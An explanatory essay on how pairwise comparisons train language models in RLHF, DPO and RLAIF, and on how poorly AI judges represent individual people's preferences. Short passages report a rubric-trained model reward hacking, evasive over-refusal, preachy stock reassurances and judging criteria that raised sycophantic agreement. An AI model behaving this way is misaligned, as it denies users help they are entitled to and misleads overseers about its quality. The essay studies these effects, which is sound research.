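# Pairwise Comparisons in RLHF and RLAIF and How Well They Represent Individual People

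## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called the annotator, picks the better one. The annotator may be a paid worker or an ordinary user of a chatbot. Each recorded choice is a pairwise comparison, and developers use many thousands of them to push the model towards the kind of answer that people choose. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acting as an AI judge picks the better answer instead, and the rest of the process stays the same.

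Pairwise comparison suits goals that people recognise more easily than they define. Nobody has written a formula for a tactful letter, but most people can read two drafts and pick the more tactful one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of absolute scores, which is that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable. However, each comparison contains very little information. What anyone can learn from it about the person who made it depends on what was recorded and on the assumptions developers add when they turn it into a number.

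### What the record holds

Suppose a user asks for help in turning down a friend who wants to borrow money. Answer A is four sentences long and puts the refusal in the first of them. Answer B opens with a paragraph about the friendship and reaches the refusal near the end. An annotator reads both and clicks on A. The training set then gains one row:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The request for help with the refusal |
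| Chosen answer | Answer A |
| Rejected answer | Answer B |

The row usually doesn't identify the annotator. It also doesn't record how strongly they preferred A, or why. They may like short answers, value candour, or have noticed a clumsy phrase in B's second paragraph, and the row would be the same in each case.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes precise the point that a choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons for it. The paper starts from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Once two answers have been marked against the same rubric, anyone can add up the weights to find the winner, but knowing the winner isn't enough to work out which criteria each answer met. Suppose a correct final answer has weight 2 and supporting reasoning has weight 1. An answer with the right result and no reasoning beats one with good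 reasoning and the wrong result, two points to one. It also beats an answer with neither. Someone who knows only that it won can't tell whether the losing answer had good reasoning.

### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for every answer, including answers that no annotator has seen. The number comes from a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a last layer that outputs a single score in place of the next word. The bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

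$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 without reaching it.

Say the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.69. The annotator did in fact choose A. Training now charges the reward model a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice that the annotator made:

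$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

For this record the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all records, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Each record's effect on the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 0.69 if the annotator picks B, so the less expected choice has the larger effect.

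Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.2 and B 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The same is true of any constant, even a different one for each prompt, so the scores have no natural zero. A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that A is a good answer, since both answers could be dreadful. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Developers who want a zero have to choose one themselves. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted their scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT.

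Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predicted choice. Doubling them to 2.4 and 0.8 doubles the difference and raises A's probability from 0.69 to 0.83. The spread of the scores therefore carries information, but it combines a person's utilities with their choice steepness, β. A person's utility for an answer is how good the answer is by that person's own standards, and β is how sharply a difference in utility changes the probability of their choice. The quantity in the exponent is β times the difference in utility. Someone with a utility difference of 0.8 and a β of 1 picks A 69% of the time, and so does someone with a difference of 0.4 and a β of 2. Because comparisons determine only the product, a mild preference applied reliably can produce the same pattern of choices as a stronger one applied erratically.

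Each row omits how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer, so the scores reflect strength only through how often one answer is chosen over another. If annotators compared this pair a hundred times and picked A sixty-nine times, the loss would be lowest at a score difference of log(69/31), which is again 0.80. In practice, hardly any pair is compared that often. The loss on a single record keeps falling as the difference widens, and the many other records about similar answers keep the scores in check. How much better one answer is must therefore be inferred from how consistently annotators choose across similar answers. If a hundred different people made the hundred picks, a difference of 0.80 could represent a hundred people who all waver but lean toward A, or sixty-nine who firmly prefer A and thirty-one who firmly prefer B.

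The formula also rules out some patterns of preference. If annotators usually pick A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. Koriyama and Liang call the assumption of a single score strong, both for this reason and because a single reward function has to represent annotators who may differ.

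### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, developers use it to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The annotators don't take part in this stage, so every score is an extrapolation from their earlier choices to text they never read.

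Extrapolation is where this can go wrong. Comparisons cover a small region of all possible answers, mostly the sort that the starting model writes. If training pushes the language model far outside that region, it will land on answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

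Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the language model in training and π_start is the model it began as. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers that π generates, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_start(y|x). The weight λ determines how strongly drift from π_start is penalized. Most papers call this weight β, but here β already stands for choice steepness. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

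The objective has a known best solution. The ideal model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

so it takes the starting model's habits and tilts them towards reward. Return to the refusal letter and pretend that A and B are the only possible answers and that the starting model writes each half the time. With λ at 1, the ideal model writes A 69% of the time, exactly as often as the annotators would choose it. With λ at 0.5 the figure is 83%, and with λ at 0.1 it is 99.97%. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs at 0.02. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and real models have countless answers to choose among, so these percentages show a direction and no more. But the direction matters for anybody who would have picked B. A lean of 69 to 31 in the records can become near-certainty in what the model writes.

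The arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't affect the ideal model either. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies each answer's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions give the same predicted choices and the same ideal model if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

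### Skipping the reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It rests on turning the solution above around. If the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the ideal model:

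$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The reward of an answer is λ times the logarithm of how much likelier training has made it, plus a term c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. That last term is hopeless to compute, as it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to one prompt, and there c(x) drops out, for the same reason that adding 10 to both scores changed nothing. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

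$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the same curve as before.

In the refusal letter example with λ = 0.1, training starts with two identical models, so both logarithms are zero, the implied probability of choosing A is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes A twice as likely as it was and B half as likely, the odds of A against B rise fourfold. The implied difference in reward becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. For the implied difference to reach the full 0.8, the odds would have to rise roughly 3,000-fold, which corresponds to the 99.97% given earlier.

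The loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a simpler version without it, which raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, could make the model's text degenerate. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

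DPO makes training considerably simpler, but it uses the same three fields (the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer) and still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption to link them to a score. A model trained with DPO therefore can't learn anything about an annotator that the comparisons don't show.

### From robots to text

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Researchers had trained systems on rankings before, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the score. Instead, annotators compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.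 About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

Besides choosing one clip over the other, their annotators could mark the two as equally good, and the record then split its weight evenly between them. They could also declare a pair impossible to compare, and the researchers then left it out of the data. In a forced choice, by contrast, an annotator must pick one answer and cannot report a tie, a conflict or indecision. Still, the reward model's training data did not show which pairs people had been unable to compare.

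Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the model for human error. Under plain Bradley–Terry, the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference between the options grows. But people misclick at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random. With this assumption, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the better option is 67% instead of 69% at a difference of 0.8, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

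The contractors worked from task descriptions one or two sentences long. When they judged whether a simulated robot was running well, they applied a goal the researchers had set, and in many of these tasks the researchers could check the outcome against a true score. Judging a letter to a friend doesn't come with a set goal or a true score in the same way. When *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, its authors sent the annotation company Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They still found significant disagreement between annotators who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. They also warned against testing a model on the same people who trained it. Such a test can show that the model fits those people's choices, but not whether the choices capture what anyone cares about.

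*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its annotators agreed with each other on 72% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers did not agree much more often among themselves. Their agreement was about 65% on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, rising to about 95% when they had discussed the pairs.

### InstructGPT and its forty annotators

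OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, on the wide range of requests people send to a language model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

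Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and made yes-or-no judgements on matters such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, between four and nine of them, and the interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and thirty-six for nine, and dropped the ties. The reward model's loss uses only the order within each remaining pair, as if the annotator had made a forced choice. Training therefore left out the ratings and yes-or-no judgements, which held some evidence of how strongly annotators preferred one answer and why.

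Splitting rankings into pairs also makes a dataset look bigger than it is. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. But when one person ranks nine answers in a single sitting, that ranking yields thirty-six pairs that overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt in one batch prevented the overfitting.

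The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test and kept out of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so selecting like-minded people can't fully explain the agreement. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers then split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others, so they generalized reasonably well to new annotators from the same vendors working under the same instructions. Because of cost, only one annotator judged most pairs, so it is unknown whether a second person would have chosen differently on those pairs.

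It is harder to say what the choices were evidence of. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer what the user wanted, so the annotator of the refusal letter would be guessing at a stranger's taste. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first during the final evaluation. An annotator could therefore choose A in one phase and B in the other without any change in values. Researchers also settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whose waiting list had begun with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

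Judged by annotators' preferences, the training worked very well. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

### Comparisons among other rewards

The training objective does not require the reward to come from comparisons. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a language model to judge whether a coding agent's work is correct, keeps the objective and its drift penalty but sets the reward by a rule, giving +1 if the model's verdict matches the outcome of the software tests and −1 if it doesn't. This practice, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become central in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against a known solution or a test suite. Annotators'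 taste plays no part beyond the decision about what to check.

Most requests have no answer key, and a second alternative has spread for these since 2025. Developers write a rubric for each prompt, a language model marks the answer against each criterion, and the weighted marks add up to the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential ones (such as critical facts and safety checks), important ones (such as key reasoning), optional ones (such as style), and pitfalls. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as the current families of reward for language models. It adds that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length even where correctness is checkable, citing 2026 work by Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi.

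The families are easy to combine. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts checkable and judged criteria into one rubric, so a purely checkable reward is the case where a program can settle every item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the area, reports an experiment in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

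Comparisons are still used, but many now help to test or write the criteria for judging answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses it to predict which of two answers won a recorded comparison. Both are rewarded when the prediction is right, so the comparison serves as a test of the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses comparisons between answers during training to add criteria for faults that the original rubric missed. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

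In other methods, a language model makes the comparisons, which still supply the reward directly. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs using criteria adapted to each case. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies one criterion at a time. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each answer with every other answer written for the same prompt, and the answer's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. An answer that beats five of seven others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Calculating this win rate doesn't require a Bradley–Terry fit. The criterion gives a reason for each choice, which the InstructGPT record lacked, though a model rather than a person made the choice.

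Laboratories also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares the V4-Pro model's Chinese functional writing with that of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. In the category of reports, V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons, lost 162 and tied 15. The paper also compares two ways of searching for answers to easy factual questions, which tied in 43 of 196 comparisons. Dropping ties, as the InstructGPT researchers did before fitting their reward model, would have removed more than a fifth of that second set.

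It is harder to establish how much of any current commercial model's reward still comes from human comparisons. Research papers show what developers can do, and evaluation results don't reveal how a model was trained. The role of each method is clearer. Programs are used for what they can check, rubrics cover qualities that somebody can write down in advance, and comparisons remain useful for the other judgements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of what rubrics can miss. It describes a model that was trained against rubrics and then evaluated by two sorts of AI judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it, asked which answer was better overall, preferred the model as it had been before training. The second group may have biases of its own, but most likely the model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria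 at the expense of something that nobody had listed.

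## Comparisons made by AI judges

In RLAIF, an AI judge replaces the human annotator. A human comparison is at least evidence that one person preferred one answer to another. An AI judge's comparison shows what a model outputs when given two answers and an instruction, and tracing that output back to anyone's preferences takes some work.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used an AI judge to train a harmless assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They objected to human comparisons partly because annotators had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. They also objected that nobody can read and summarize tens of thousands of comparisons, so they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, that people could read and debate.

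The process starts with a model that human comparisons have already made helpful, with no attention to harm. It answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a second model on the rewritten answers. Comparisons come in after that:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
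2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and builds a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One of the principles asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The AI judge, usually a language model with no feedback training of its own, receives this text up to the point where the answer should follow.
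4. The researchers take the probabilities that the judge gives to A and to B and rescale them to sum to one. These two numbers are the label.

Say the judge gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.1, with the remainder on other words. The label is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With p as the label for A, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -p\,\log \sigma(r_A-r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log \sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

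which is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. Here that means a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A human record has p = 1, so its loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The AI label sets a target for the gap, and so it seems to supply the strength of preference that human records lack. However, the number measures how confident a model is about the next letter. No person need have a preference of that strength.

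Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually included a verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41. The size of the gap therefore depended partly on a setting the developers chose.

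The system still relied heavily on people. Its reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the AI judge replaced annotators only for harmlessness. Annotators also did the final testing, and they preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness comparisons. Some of that preference may come from a change in instructions. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness data, it asked only for the more harmless answer. In the final tests, it told annotators to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, which put assistants trained on the older data at a disadvantage.

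When trained too much, the AI-feedback model became preachy and added stock reassurances to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Human comparisons are harder to adjust this way, because a similar change would require new instructions and new data.

### RLAIF against RLHF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared training on human and AI feedback, which Constitutional AI had not done. They took pairs of answers that annotators had already compared and had the large version of PaLM 2 compare them again. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small starting model. Three new raters ranked each set of resulting answers, without ties. Because longer answers tend to win, the researchers also estimated win rates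 for answers of equal length.

| Comparison by human raters | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF beats starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF beats starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In a third task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

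The models trained on AI and human labels were about equally popular, which is surprising given how often the AI judge and the human annotators disagreed. With its best prompts, the judge matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, all of which the annotators had felt confident about. It matched on 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The reward model trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels, for example 68% against 76% on helpful dialogue. A reward model's accuracy on recorded choices is thus an imperfect guide to how much people will like the model it trains.

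An even split between RLAIF and RLHF is also an average across raters, and it could hide firm but opposite preferences among them. The result is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels when the goal is to please raters on average, but not that the AI judge's choices match any particular rater's.

Lee and colleagues also had a judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training instead of comparing answers, which worked at least as well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began with pairwise comparisons and then spread to evaluating models and to rewards based on rubrics. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study from Amazon by He, Qi and colleagues, lists comparing models, reward modelling and building benchmarks as current uses of AI judges. A statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers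 recent work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. These sources show what AI judges were used for in 2025 and 2026, but not what share of a given commercial model's training data the judges produce.

### Whose preferences an AI label expresses

The 2026 survey treats an AI label as a proxy for the probability that a human would choose one answer over the other. It examines how well the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects what the trained model learns. But this definition doesn't specify which human, and it could reasonably refer to at least three groups of people.

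The people who write the principles have the most visible influence on an AI judge's comparisons. Anthropic's researchers picked their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. What the writers emphasise carries through to the trained model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Meta in which judging criteria built on values such as supportiveness modestly increased a small model's inappropriate agreement with users.

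A principle rarely decides a comparison by itself. In the letter to the friend who wants a loan, a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person might refuse in the first sentence, so as not to keep the friend waiting, or might begin with the friendship. The judge's choice between these versions depends on patterns in its training text, and so on what millions of strangers wrote about politeness. If the judge was itself trained with RLHF, its choice also depends on the choices of its own annotators. None of these people knew about the letter, and nobody can list them. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can pass into its labels and then grow during training.

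The user has the least influence. A model wrote 140,335 of the 182,831 harmful prompts in Constitutional AI, so more than three-quarters of the comparisons on those prompts had no user to satisfy. Annotators who were trying to provoke a bad answer wrote the other prompts. Even when a real person sends a sincere request, a judge with only the prompt and a principle has no information about that person's preferences except what the prompt reveals.

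In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues changed the first of these influences by letting a sample of the public write the principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to craft constitutions, describes the steps. Members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them. The organisers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand into principles, and fine-tuned a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

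The same work objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That seems right, and individual views are lost even before training. The constitution doesn't reflect votes against the guidelines that were adopted, and even people who voted for a guideline have to accept the organisers' rewording of it and then the judge's reading of that wording in each comparison. *C3AI* adds that researchers had not yet established how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. A public constitution makes the choice of principles more legitimate, but the labels still can't differ between users.

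### Choosing as a particular person would

A developer could try to fix this by giving the judge a description of a person, or a sample of their past choices, and asking it to pick the answer that person would pick. When tested against people's actual choices, judges are much less accurate at predicting an individual's preferences than average preferences.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave four language models profiles of real people and asked them which of two options fit each person. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4, the best model overall, was right 73% of the time on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with chatbots. Its accuracy was 64% on answers to opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to distressing news articles. It scored 95% on a set of Reddit profiles, but one of the options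 in that set plainly restated something in the profile, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

Humans did about as well as GPT-4 with the same information. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three outsiders who read the profile was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. This suggests that the task is hard largely because the profiles leave out most of what determines a person's choice.

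A person's past choices should help an AI judge predict their other choices better than a profile does. In a study by He and colleagues, 32 trained annotators compared answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, and then explained their choices while watching a replay of their session. The researchers showed a judge up to eight of one annotator's choices and asked it to predict that person's others. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without any examples, the judge was right 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. The researchers recommend giving the judge eight examples with the annotator's spoken reasons for each, which raised one model's accuracy from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness.

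Some of this gain comes from learning about the individual. Averaged over all setups, examples from the right annotator beat examples from other annotators by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the judges did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most common label. The hardest items are those on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, because predicting the majority's view is always wrong there. The judges got 37% and 36% of these right on the two tasks, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. They did worst on people who often disagreed with others and, for helpfulness, on people who often chose "neutral". He and colleagues did not ask annotators to repeat their judgements later, so we don't know how often the annotators would have agreed with their own earlier choices.

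Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these experiments. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They drew facts about users from real chatbot conversations and had models write a personalised answer that used relevant facts and a generic one that didn't. Three annotators and five AI judges then rated which answer was better. The annotators found the personalised answer no better than the generic one 54.6% of the time. Every AI judge rated personalised answers higher than the humans did. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

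That result is harder to interpret because the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, so no judge could have matched them all perfectly. The annotators were also outsiders, not the users whose conversations supplied the facts. The study clearly shows that AI judges favour personalisation more than human readers do, but how well either group represents the users remains open. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

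### Order bias

AI judges are also influenced by things that should not affect their choice, and the order of the answers is the easiest of these to measure. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries twice, swapping the positions the second time. The large PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while the smallest model did so for 56%, nearly always the second.

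They averaged the judge's probabilities from the two runs. If the judge gives the short refusal letter a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. Averaging cancels a constant bias towards one position, but it can also hide a judge's failure to compare the letters. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever letter comes first produces a label of 0.5, the same label as a judge that compares the letters and rates them equal.

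*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) asks more questions to get a steadier number. Its judge compares pairs of personas on behalf of simulated users. The researchers vary both the order of the options and which of them carries the label A, which gives four versions of the question, and they sample four answers to each. If n of the four answers favour one option, that version contributes

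$$\log\frac{n+\tfrac12}{4-n+\tfrac12}$$

and the average of the four values, passed through the same σ curve as before, gives the probability. A judge that follows position alone contributes +log 9 in two versions and −log 9 in the other two, so the result is again one half. When all sixteen answers agree, the probability is 0.9. That happened for 38% to 41% of pairs, so the method can't tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one. Repeated questions also measure only the judge's consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong about a person.

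Developers can instead discard every verdict that changes with the order, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) did with judges playing different personas. In one comparison, this removed 14% to 29% of the summary verdicts, depending on the persona, and 17% to 30% of the image caption verdicts. Win rates then cover only the remaining pairs, which are probably the easier ones. More worryingly, rewording the persona descriptions raised the share of order-dependent verdicts for one persona from 49.4% to 73.4% in one comparison, whereas paraphrasing a description of a real person doesn't change that person's preferences. Most of the study's main findings held after the rewording, so the problem affects individual verdicts more than overall trends.

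### The judge's own tastes

According to research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), automatic evaluators tend to favour longer answers and share several biases with human raters. Measuring a judge's agreement with human annotators can't expose the biases they share, because a judge that favours longer answers looks accurate when the annotators favour them too.

Zhang and colleagues found a preference more specific to personalisation, about answers that mention a personal detail without using it. Suppose the person refusing the loan is a nurse. An answer can mention her job and still give her the same letter anyone else would get. The annotators were indifferent to such mentions, with a difference of 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Several openly available models rated answers with such mentions higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower.

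Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This correlation comes from only five models, so it is suggestive at best. If it holds up, a developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers will reward the model's habits and record them as the user's preferences.

Adding more AI judges may not help, because different models could agree on a judgement that people don't share. When Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect an answer, each annotator picked about 20% of them and the models picked 40% to 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with one another at 0.60, the annotators with one another at 0.43, and the models with the annotators at only 0.30. Training a small model on human judgements raised the share of its picks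 that matched the annotators' majority from 27% to 61%. Training helped much less with judging the overall quality of an answer, where reward models trained on human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3, no better than the best judges without that training.

### Thin profiles

Dong and colleagues use the term "persona sparsity" for a shortage of relevant facts in a profile. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink. A judge that has to choose anyway can only rely on a learned stereotype of doctors.

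An AI judge that relies on an accurate stereotype can still be consistently wrong about the people who don't fit it. Suppose the judge knows only that a user is a retired teacher, and 60% of retired teachers would pick the gentler of two refusal letters. The judge will be right most often if it picks the gentler letter for all of them. It will then be right 60% of the time, but every time this choice comes up, it will be wrong about the same 40%, who prefer directness.

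Longer profiles don't solve the problem if a model has filled them with guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that facts extracted from real conversations were often doubtful. The most common error was treating one event as a lasting trait, such as concluding from a single translation request that the user is learning French. Another was treating fiction as fact, as when a model recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience based on an invented cover letter. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag unsupported facts and sent those back for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. This makes a profile more accurate, but it can't add information the user never revealed.

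Dong and colleagues proposed letting the judge report low confidence. They asked it to state its certainty from 1 to 100 and separated its answers at a threshold of 80. For GPT-4 the results were:

| Dataset | Confident cases | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 120 of 991 | about 90% | 70% |
| Opinion surveys | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Reactions to news | 4 of 506 | 4 out of 4 | 59% |

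The judge's stated confidence is informative, at least for strong models, though GPT-3.5's was nearly useless. The drawback of relying on stated confidence is that the judge is of little help in most cases.

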